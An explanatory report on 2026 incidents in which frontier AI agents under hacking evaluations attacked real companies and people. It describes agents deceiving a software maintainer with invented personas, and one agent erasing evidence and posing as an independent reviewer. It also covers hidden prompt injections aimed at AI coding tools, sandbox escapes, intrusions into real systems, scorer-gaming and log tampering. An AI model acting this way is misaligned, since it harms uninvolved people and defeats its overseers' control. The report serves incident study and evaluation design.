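# Testing whether frontier AI models attempt harmful actions on the open internet, and how evaluators should report what they find

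## What is being tested, and by whom?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms test how well these models can break into computer systems, partly to judge how much they could help a criminal and partly to decide what safeguards a release needs. The targets in these tests are fictional companies on simulated networks. In the summer of 2026, however, several tests ended with models acting against real companies and people. In one test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model made up online identities, without being asked to, to get malicious code past the maintainer of a public software project.

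### The parts of a test

Suppose an evaluator invents a shipping company, connects four computers to represent its office network, and puts a file containing a random string of characters on the innermost one. The evaluator then gives an AI model a command line on a fifth computer and a single instruction, to find the string. A model that uses tools in this way to work through a task over many steps is an *agent*. It types a command, reads the reply and chooses the next command, continuing until it finds the string or runs out of time or budget. Each attempt is a *run*. Evaluators usually make several runs of the same task because an agent rarely takes the same path twice. The *transcript* of a run contains the instructions, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts (its *chain of thought*), the commands and the replies. Published extracts sometimes summarise the reasoning instead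 of quoting it. A diagram from AISI's technical report on its July case, which Willison (2026) described on his weblog, labels the model's reasoning "summarised".

A *capture-the-flag task* is a hacking exercise in which the goal is to retrieve a hidden string, called the "flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model gets a fictional scenario, learns that the flag is on another machine on the network, and may use any method to retrieve it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 such challenges and has since added other benchmarks.

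The shipping company's four computers form a very small *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. Evaluators build ranges because a capture-the-flag task tends to test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion, as AISI points out, involves a sequence of dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network. The goal on a range can still be some kind of flag.

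Current ranges are much larger than the example. Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December 2026, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps and did not plant a path through it. AISI told the agents only to obtain a credential that gives administrative control of the research machines. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI listed many caveats, including that the range had no human defenders and that an error in the router's set-up gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

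The fifth computer, where the agent works, is normally a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. OpenAI uses virtual computers in the cloud, which restrict what code a model can run and how its actions can affect the outside world, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Isolation can be partial. In the July exercise described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other infrastructure but let them use the internet.

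A member of the public who asked a commercial model to attack the shipping company would probably run into a *cyber classifier*, the developer's filter for dangerous hacking requests and outputs. Evaluators often work with the classifier off, since otherwise they would be measuring the filter as much as the model. The model still has whatever it learned in training about acceptable conduct. The Claude models in Anthropic's cases, for example, ran without classifiers and without the usual monitoring for misuse, but they had gone through the company's safety training. (Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions for some tests, and did not use them here.)

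The *scope* of a test is the set of targets that the evaluator intends the agent to attack, together with the methods the evaluator intends it to use. In the example, the only targets are the four computers. An agent that fails to get into them and then writes to an employee of a real shipping company has taken an *unsanctioned action*, even if nobody had forbidden it. Evaluators have often left the scope unstated. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted from the technical report that AISI had not "explicitly told" its agents what they must not do on the internet. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and Anthropic now thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly marked which systems were in and out of scope.

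### Capability and propensity

Evaluators can test a model's *capability* to carry out an attack or its *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do under given conditions, such as whether it will attack someone nobody asked it to attack. The 2026 cases combined the two, which require quite different tests.

A capability test measures the most a model can do. In the shipping company example, the evaluator removes the filters, supplies good tools and a generous budget, and allows many attempts. One success shows that the model can break in, but it isn't evidence of the model's propensity to do so, because breaking in was the assignment. To test propensity, the evaluator might make the flag unreachable, place a second simulated company within the agent's reach with no apparent connection to the task, and count the runs in which the agent attacks it. They would then repeat the test with an explicit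 prohibition in the instructions, or with an easier task, to see what changes the count. The test conditions would have to resemble those about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion.

Propensity tests are part of the study of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits set for it. AISI's researchers consider this a "significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring capability. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* tested whether three Claude models, acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, would attempt to sabotage safety research. None did, although two of the models often refused certain tasks. The researchers put much of their effort into realism because a model may recognise a test (*evaluation awareness*) and behave differently in it. Their new tool made the models mention the possibility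 of a test much less often, but the models could still tell alignment tests from ordinary work when asked. The researchers also conceded that their method could miss a sophisticated model that might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

AISI's exercise of July 2026 was a capability test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) calls it a "cyber capability evaluation", and its immediate purpose was to compare a new range with an existing one. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, as a by-product of the test.

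An incidental finding like this can show that a behaviour occurs, but it is much weaker evidence of how often. AISI did not offer ten in 122 as a general rate, because it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. The classifiers were off and the agent had open internet access, a combination not available to the public. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. The agent's incentive to go out of scope also varied between runs in ways that nobody controlled. An agent that gets through the simulated network quickly has little reason to look for another way in, so a run with no out-of-scope actions may reflect the agent's skill more than its restraint.

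The accident does, however, have one merit that designed tests struggle to match, because the people the model dealt with were real. What the model took them to be is a separate and difficult question. The maintainer refused the malicious code, so the episode shows little about whether the model could have succeeded. That failure doesn't weaken the evidence of propensity, since the model did attempt the attack.

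In the autumn, AISI deliberately returned to studying propensity. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that took most of the July actions, and models from other developers into simulated copies of the evaluation. They studied what the models did and how they justified it.

### The evaluators and their access

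AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). As a trusted testing partner, it can have the cyber classifiers switched off.

Irregular, a private firm used by both Anthropic and OpenAI, supplies test environments and helps to run the tests. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent evaluation organisation whose role in the 2026 cases was to review them afterwards. It investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models with Redwood Research, another outside group, and both Anthropic and AISI announced that they were arranging reviews with METR. The developers' own teams also do much of the testing. For example, OpenAI was running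 an internal evaluation when it led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access to the model, sometimes before its release, and for a capability test they need it without its filters. To reconstruct an incident, they also need the transcripts and a way to run the model again. For instance, Anthropic's discussions with METR covered all the transcripts from its three incidents and "sampling access" to the relevant models, which is the ability to give a model inputs and collect its outputs. Even AISI, a government evaluator, needs companies' consent to examine their models, because its agreements with them are voluntary.

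### Three routes to the live internet

The evaluator of the shipping company might connect the fifth computer to the internet on purpose, somebody might leave the connection open by mistake, or the agent might escape a sandbox that was meant to be closed. Cases of all three kinds happened in 2026, and they mean different things.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they would have what a capable human attacker would have, including the ability to download tools. Willison was surprised that there was no network sandboxing at all, and thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" with the classifiers also off. Because the agents were allowed on the internet, only what they did there could be out of scope.

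In Anthropic's cases, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. An agent that has been told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. The open connection may have been partly a design choice by one of the companies. Anthropic wrote that neither company had known of it, but according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, a person familiar with the matter said that the sandbox had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

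OpenAI's agents ran in an environment that let them install software packages through an internal server but otherwise blocked internet access. They got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server's software (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had therefore taken an unsanctioned action before they touched anyone else's systems.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

Hugging Face was the only victim to disclose first. Developers or evaluators made the other announcements, reporting on their own tests. By late October, The Indian Express had reported that Google and China's Moonshot AI were among the developers that had disclosed undesired behaviour by agents.

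- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an intrusion into its systems by an AI agent.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible, during an internal test of hacking ability.
- **30 July:** Anthropic discloses that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April.
- **4 August:** AISI discloses 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
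- **4 August:** OpenAI discloses that its models, in a test with Irregular, broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, as Axios reported.
- **August:** Meta discloses a case of its own; AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) lists it as similar to AISI's, with a model reportedly exploiting a flaw in a real third-party service.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its technical report, which put the number of Hugging Face production servers on which its agents ran code at 41, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
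- **26 August:** METR and Redwood Research publish their independent investigation of the same incident.
- **9 September:** Anthropic publishes an analysis of the incident in which Mythos 5 released a malicious software package, as noted by Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

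## What did the UK institute's open-internet runs find in July 2026?

AISI used seven models in its comparison of the two cyber ranges. The 19 unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, in ten of the 122 runs. A single agent took most of them, and it spent more than a day on an attack involving two software developers unconnected with the test.

### The set-up

Järviniemi and colleagues later published the general instructions given to Mythos 5 in the most serious run. AISI cast the model as a cybersecurity expert in a capture-the-flag competition. It gave the model a computer with standard attack tools, allowed it to install more, and offered advice such as "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". The range imitated three connected corporate networks, and the final flag was on a web server in the third.

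Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI normally allowed open internet access in its cyber tests at the time. AISI already controlled network access more finely in its other evaluations. The agents remained separated from AISI's own systems, and AISI found no attempt to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI itself.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
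|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures are not a fair comparison of the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) pointed out that AISI had not shown that it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under matching conditions. AISI also found that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected lines of behaviour, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

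### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious run was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker breaks into a system by corrupting software that its users install. The software was a small open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers publish and collaborate on code. Anyone can propose a change to such a project by opening a *pull request*. The project's *maintainer* reads it and decides whether to merge it into the version that everybody downloads.

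The agent reached this project through two coincidences, which The Hacker News reconstructed from AISI's technical report. It had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a project whose name matched a word from the range's fictional theme. That project led it to a second developer, whose email provider also appeared in network records the agent had collected during the run. Neither developer was connected to AISI.

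Both clues were almost worthless as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues explain that the agent had found the project by searching for words from the theme, so the resemblance between the two was not further evidence of a link. The network records showed only that some machine had looked up common internet services, which is no reason to connect that machine with this developer.

From these clues the agent planned to put malicious code into the second developer's software, wait for a machine inside the range to install it as an automatic update, and then take control of that machine. The Hacker News judged every step in this reasoning to be wrong but thought the agent's technique was good. The agent researched both developers and estimated when its target would be online. It also needed a GitHub account, and GitHub suspended two that it opened but not a third.

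A run as long as this one produces more text than a model can take in at once. The usual remedy is *compaction*, which replaces the earlier record with a summary, usually written by a model, so that the agent can continue. Järviniemi and colleagues compacted the transcript at the point where the agent was about to open its pull request, and the summary clearly shows the agent's plans. The agent had already posted a false bug report on the project, asking the maintainer to run a script that would have given the agent control of any computer that ran it. While it watched for a response, the agent held back a pull request to use if none came.

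The summary also called the two developers "personas" and listed the attack on the project as the main way forward. An agent that continues from a summary like this starts with the mistake stated as fact and no longer has the thin evidence behind it.

The pull request was presented as a fix for a crash, and it contained both a working fix and malicious code. If the maintainer had merged it, the malicious code would have compromised anyone developing the software and anyone who later downloaded the finished program.

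Someone who read the code then warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. AISI did not name him, but SC Media identifies him as 24-year-old Sinan Can Demir. The agent denied the accusation and rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then substituted a new version of the malicious code while claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake. It used three versions in all, replacing the old one whenever somebody exposed it.

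The agent also posted from a second GitHub account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". A diagram in AISI's technical report, which Willison described in detail, includes a summary of the model's reasoning about the second account's comment. The model planned to wait a few minutes after its own denial before posting, so that the comment would look like independent feedback. This shows that the agent intended readers to believe that two people were speaking, whatever it thought about who those readers were, and that it had not simply lost track of its accounts.

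None of it worked, and the maintainer closed the pull request. The agent had considered continuing under a new identity. The timeline in AISI's diagram runs to 34.5 hours and includes the opening of the pull request and the public warning. Pinsent Masons reported that AISI had never before seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person.

### Messages to people, AI tools and other agents

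As well as using the project's public pages, the agent wrote to both developers under invented identities and sent them five file transfers. Two carried malicious files, and with the other three the agent tried to persuade a person to merge the code. Thubron adds in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the agent signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer.

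The agent wrote some of its text for other AI tools. Many developers let an AI assistant read incoming bug reports, and the assistant may mistake an instruction inside a report for one from its user. Exploiting this weakness is called *prompt injection*. The agent hid such instructions in a bug report, where a program could read them but a person looking at the page would not see them. It addressed them to AI tools and named Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It also left a message for the next AI agent, written in the style of an automated system, that falsely described the pull request as approved and waiting to be merged.

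The agent tried this because it had inferred that an AI was maintaining the project. It based that inference on a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which was a mistake, since many human developers use such assistants and keep such a file. The attempt could still have caused harm, because a human maintainer's assistant might also have obeyed the instructions, and the attack could then have succeeded without deceiving a person.

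iTnews reported that in a separate run, another Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents on the same test could find and use them. It later added instructions for how they should coordinate. Agents in subsequent runs found this material and followed the instructions. AISI counts this collaboration between agents that were supposed to be independent among its four most significant findings.

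AISI gave each agent its own sandbox, but all of them could read and write on the same public website, which let them communicate and influence one another's runs. An agent that finds a working account and a set of instructions is closer to an out-of-scope action than one that starts from nothing, so the ten affected runs are not ten independent observations.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run and appear to be the two that Thubron describes: the agent put a malicious server on the public internet, and it broke into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created. At least one Mythos 5 agent had published its login details, so breaking in may have required very little. To get its tools online, the agent registered accounts with six providers of internet services and got past four CAPTCHAs. It designed the server to exploit a known weakness in the machine that AISI had set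 as the target. The attack failed because the agent had configured the server so that no real machine would have contacted it. Agents in four Mythos 5 runs also independently exposed their attack tools to the internet.

The server differed from the campaign against the maintainer because its target was the machine the agent was supposed to attack, and only the method was out of scope. The agent used real companies' services and risked leaving attack tools where others could reach them, but it was not trying to get malicious code onto a stranger's computer. The total of 19 covers both kinds of action, so it is a poor measure of severity.

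### Real effects and first responses

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it did find that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. In the clearest case, a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code ran it in an isolated environment of the kind security researchers use for dangerous programs. The agent briefly had access to that environment while the code was running. If the person had run the code on an ordinary computer, the agent would have had access to whatever the owner kept there.

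The agents also left accounts, posts and code on real services. AISI notified GitHub before it published its report, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left and to notify the GitHub users the model had interacted with. Anthropic later wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". The developers received deceptive messages, at least one of them had to deal with a malicious pull request, and a stranger spent time examining it. AISI found no harm, so it evidently didn't count these effects as harm.

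AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being alert. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. AISI staff ended the runs on 28 July, within an hour of an alert from the institute's general security monitoring.

OpenAI confirmed AISI's findings, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic left the case out of its September analysis of its own incidents but said that it planned to assess the AISI transcripts. It published that detailed assessment on 23 October, the same day that AISI published an account of its own alignment investigation. Anthropic and AISI had shared and discussed their findings beforehand, under terms that allowed a small number of researchers at each to read the transcripts without redactions, so their reports are separate but not fully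 independent.

### AISI's explanation

AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Pinsent Masons. In the accompanying post, AISI discussed persistence first. The agents were trying to complete the task, and when the obvious methods failed they looked for others, some of which involved real people. AISI never told an agent to deceive anyone, and it regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the goal. However, its instructions did encourage persistence by telling the agent not to give up and to try different methods. Such instructions are normal for a hacking competition, and harmless as long as every available method stays inside the competition.

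The task was also hard, and AISI accidentally made it harder with the error in some prompts, which made the task look unsolvable within the scope. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" solutions. An agent facing such a task should stop and say that it cannot finish. The general instructions explained how to submit a flag but not what to do if the agent could not find one.

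AISI found that agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The faulty prompt was therefore not necessary for the behaviour. An agent with correct instructions can also get stuck, and may conclude that there is no legitimate way to solve the task. The prompt may still have made a large difference, but it's hard to know because AISI's post does not give the number of such runs, or the share of correctly configured runs in which agents stayed within scope.

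Two of AISI's other factors concern what allowed the agents to proceed. First, AISI had granted internet access for downloading tools and did not anticipate that agents would use it to target people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. Second, it had no live monitoring designed for this kind of test. Better monitoring might have made a 34-hour attack much shorter, but its absence does not help explain why the agent began the attack.

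AISI had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. AISI wrote that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The agents did have some limits. Järviniemi and colleagues' summary of the most serious run lists three things that were out of scope: the agent's own network, a support network and a logging server. All three were part of the exercise, and the list does not mention the internet.

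That omission does not amount to permission. When Järviniemi and colleagues later questioned Mythos 5, it very occasionally argued that the maintainer must be part of the simulation, partly because the list of exclusions did not cover real people. The researchers classed this argument as invalid because nobody would expect such a list to name an unrelated developer. For the same reason, AISI can call the actions out of scope while accepting that it had not forbidden them, since the target it gave the agents did not include strangers on GitHub.

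Whether an agent broke the wording of its prompt is a narrower question, and the answer could differ between runs. For example, a prompt that permits attacks only from certain machines would rule out using a server on the public internet, even if it never mentioned the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues published the scope list only for the Mythos 5 run, so their report doesn't establish whether GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions broke an instruction or only went beyond what AISI had intended.

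### Was the outcome predictable?

Willison found the attacks unsurprising and thought the set-up was enough to explain them. In its own account, published the day before, AISI accepted that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It argued that testing a model's maximum capability requires permissive conditions, and that other evaluators of frontier models commonly used the same ones. But it had not anticipated how far the agents would go.

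Willison has the stronger argument on containment. The test was meant to measure how well the models could attack, yet AISI relied on those same models to leave the rest of the internet alone. AISI now says that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

The set-up does less to explain what the agents did. All 122 runs had open internet access and no cyber classifiers, and in 112 of them AISI found no unsanctioned action. That is weak evidence of restraint, since some agents may never have needed another route, but it shows that these conditions alone were not enough to cause unsanctioned action. The missing classifiers also do little to explain the false identities and the altered record. Developers build cyber classifiers to block dangerous hacking, and they rely mainly on a model's training to keep it from lying to strangers. AISI left that training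 in place and was confident enough in it to omit an explicit prohibition. How surprising the result is depends largely on whether the reader shared that confidence.

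## How did models reach real systems in tests meant to be closed?

Unlike AISI, the evaluators in the other 2026 cases believed their agents had no internet access. Most of these cases happened in test environments built by Irregular, where the connection was open by mistake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke through OpenAI's controls.

### A fictional company with a real name

Several of the disclosures stem from one test. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it measures whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data in the company's live database. The agent has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular gave the agent the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated machines. The company was fictional, but its name matched a real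 internet domain. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one, which it attributes to human error and to the domain being little known.

In the vast majority of runs, the agents stayed inside the simulation, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 left it in four. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access and had asked it to find the name of a user of a simulated company's chat application. In the run Anthropic later studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real company's site. Within about a hundred more actions, it had downloaded the email addresses of all the site's users, read private data and deleted a user account. It lost access when the site's server stopped responding.

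Across the four runs, the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. The model also found user accounts that looked as if a competitor in a hacking exercise had created them. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left them.

That suspicion is plausible because models from other developers attacked the same site. Irregular wrote that the incident involved "a few" of its customers and that different models had targeted the domain. The separate disclosures therefore at least partly describe repeated break-ins at the same company.

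OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) describes instructions much like Anthropic's, in which the model had to find hidden information in a simulated environment and was told that it had no internet access. It exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had identified no impact "beyond the affected site's own data", but its audit was still under way.

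Meta has disclosed the least about its case, the break-in at a third-party service. Reports named the model as Muse Spark 1.1, according to the AI Incident Database, but Meta had not confirmed either that or the fuller account of what happened inside the affected company. An Irregular spokesperson called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", as quoted in The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

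On 18 September, Google also disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* describes how this happened. In one run, the model had to retrieve information from the fictional company and guessed a password to the real company of the same name. In the other two, it searched the web for the name and found public repositories containing other companies' credentials, which it used to enter their systems. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* noted that Google did not say which Gemini model it was, only that it was not the latest.

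Google said that Gemini mistook all three websites for part of the authorised test and stopped once it determined that they belonged to real companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google also said that the companies suffered no damage and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

Stopping counts in Gemini's favour, but it had already entered each system by then. The shared name also explains only one of the three break-ins well. An agent that finds its target's name on a website may reasonably assume it has found its target, but it has less reason to assume so when it is using someone else's password. Google's explanation also depends on a claim about what the model believed. Anthropic made a similar claim about its own models in July and withdrew it in September, after deciding it had relied too much on what the models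 wrote about their beliefs.

Irregular doesn't think the name incident reveals anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site lacked several common protections and most frontier models could easily exploit it. This argument is good for capability but poor for behaviour, since the weakness of a site's defences has no bearing on whether a model should attack it. Several developers' models did attack the site, which suggests that the behaviour is fairly widespread.

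### Three cases with no shared name

Anthropic's other incidents began differently. In the best known, Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. It got online within its first 30 or so actions and decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It then spent most of the run trying to open an account there, and at one point tried to get money to pay for what it needed. Anthropic is unsure whether releasing such a package inside the simulation was the intended solution, but finds it plausible.

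But anyone could install the package from the real PyPI. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, and by then 15 outside systems had installed and run it. In July, Anthropic identified one of the 15 as a security company's scanner. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If that is right, no ordinary user ran the code.

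One vendor still suffered a real intrusion. Its scanner exposed login details while installing the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's live database. The model had not targeted or even identified this vendor when it published the package. Who was harmed depended on who happened to install it during that hour. The attack ended because the session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

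A second incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The model worked on its task as intended until the test environment automatically shut down the target machine at its 24-hour limit. The model then searched for the missing target and reached the internet through the exercise's own machines. It tested whether this internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

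The model then scanned about 9,000 possible targets. It assumed that machines near its original target were the targets of other competitors in the exercise, but they belonged to unrelated organisations. It broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and installed a means of controlling a machine remotely. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

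The remaining case, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September, is the earliest. It happened in January and involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved before training had finished. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. Because the task had become impossible, the model used the command for giving up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

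The model could not quit, so it looked for other ways to reach the target and found the same route to the internet that the research model used. It entered a third party's machine, gained administrative control and collected more credentials. It also read the personal information of one person connected with the organisation. The run ended when the model reached its text limit.

The last two cases share an obvious weakness: the test had broken and the agent was still trying to complete it. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint had even diagnosed the problem correctly. That doesn't excuse its attack on somebody else's computer, but an evaluator could have prevented it by providing a working exit command.

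Victims may not notice such attacks. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations affected in its first three incidents, and neither had detected the activity. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an intrusion did no harm.

### Do all of Irregular's cases come from one fault?

Irregular wrote in August that all the disclosures made after Anthropic's on 30 July referred to "the same underlying issue", which had originated in "a single evaluation scenario". After Google's announcement in September, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of that issue.

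| Case | What led the agent to a real system | Did the shared name play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | A real company with the target's name | Yes |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | A plan that used a public software repository | No |
| Anthropic, internal research model | A search for a target that had been shut down | No |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | A search for a way back to a target it had cut off | No |
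| OpenAI | A real domain with the target's name | Yes |
| Meta | Not confirmed by Meta | Yes, if Irregular is right |
| Google, one run | A real company with the target's name | Yes |
| Google, two runs | Web searches for the name, which turned up other companies' credentials | Indirectly |

Every case depended on internet access that should not have been there, but only some depended on the name. The phrase "a single evaluation scenario" can't describe all of them, because Anthropic said its three July incidents came from three different fictional scenarios, and the January case came from another challenge in Irregular's environment.

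The August sentence is defensible on a narrow reading. OpenAI's and Meta's disclosures both came after Anthropic's and may well concern only the test with the shared name. Read this way, the sentence leaves out the PyPI package and the research model's attack because Anthropic had itself disclosed those on 30 July. But Irregular also described the cases as "not materially separate incidents", and its post deals mainly with the test with the shared name, so a reader could easily conclude that everything resulted from one unfortunate choice of name.

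Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. He also pointed out that Irregular gave three explanations for the name: it had made a mistake, the domain was obscure, and new domains appear all the time. Only the last would call for Irregular's proposed remedy of checking the names again before each run.

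The disagreement matters in practice because closing the internet connection would have prevented every case in the table, and choosing a better name would not. A better name would probably have protected the company that shared the original one, and perhaps the companies whose credentials Gemini found. It would not have protected the security vendor or the organisations that the research model and the early Opus 4.6 attacked.

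### How Anthropic's models responded to signs of reality

Anthropic's July report compared what its three models did when the evidence suggested that their targets were real. All three had received the same false statement about internet access.

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company's system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It thought the attack was permitted because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched, and it almost never examined these reasons.

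Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and because the systems' clocks showed a date in 2026. (Models learn from text collected before their release, so the current date can look invented to them.) It never reversed this conclusion. When security scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

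The research model made more effort to find out whether the systems were real. Before attacking anyone, it ran a series of tests, but the evidence was mixed and it drew the wrong conclusion. When it later saw a real company's name, it changed its mind and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic observed in July that only the most recent of the three models had recognised that its target was real and stopped. It thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Later findings have weakened the case for such a trend. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the point where it had stopped, the model usually carried on. Anthropic's September analysis rates the Mythos 5 run as the most worrying, even though Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7. The early Opus 4.6, which is older than both, was the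 only one of the four models that tried to give up before attacking anybody.

The models also had different evidence about whether their targets were real. A working website with hundreds of users is hard to mistake for a simulation, but a software repository could be a copy, since cyber ranges often include realistic copies of outside services. Opus 4.7 could therefore tell more easily than Mythos 5 that its target was real, and its failure was about whether it had permission to act. Anthropic, which used to call the incidents mainly operational failures, now attributes them to a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness.

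### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark with an automated scorer. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but both forms of isolation failed.

METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files during the period under investigation, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research, which investigated with METR, states that they took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

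The Hugging Face attack began as a side project of the agents' effort to trick ExploitGym's scorer. Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood Research, dates the events to 7 to 13 July and reports that the agents had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent several days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

METR inferred that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This fits the order of events, because the agents already had a way to cheat and still needed to get it past the scorer. However, METR based this inference on the agents' own records, which were partly unreliable. Noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

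The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also harmed more outside organisations than OpenAI had first reported. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), the models also got into customers' environments hosted on other AI infrastructure services. Engadget reported that OpenAI's agents had carried out a similar attack earlier, in May, when they hacked RubyGems, a community-run service for distributing software written in Ruby.

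OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", a more direct admission than Google's or Irregular's. A softer description would be hard to justify, because an agent that tampers with the logs used to judge its work isn't confused about where the exercise ends.

### Misconfiguration and broken containment

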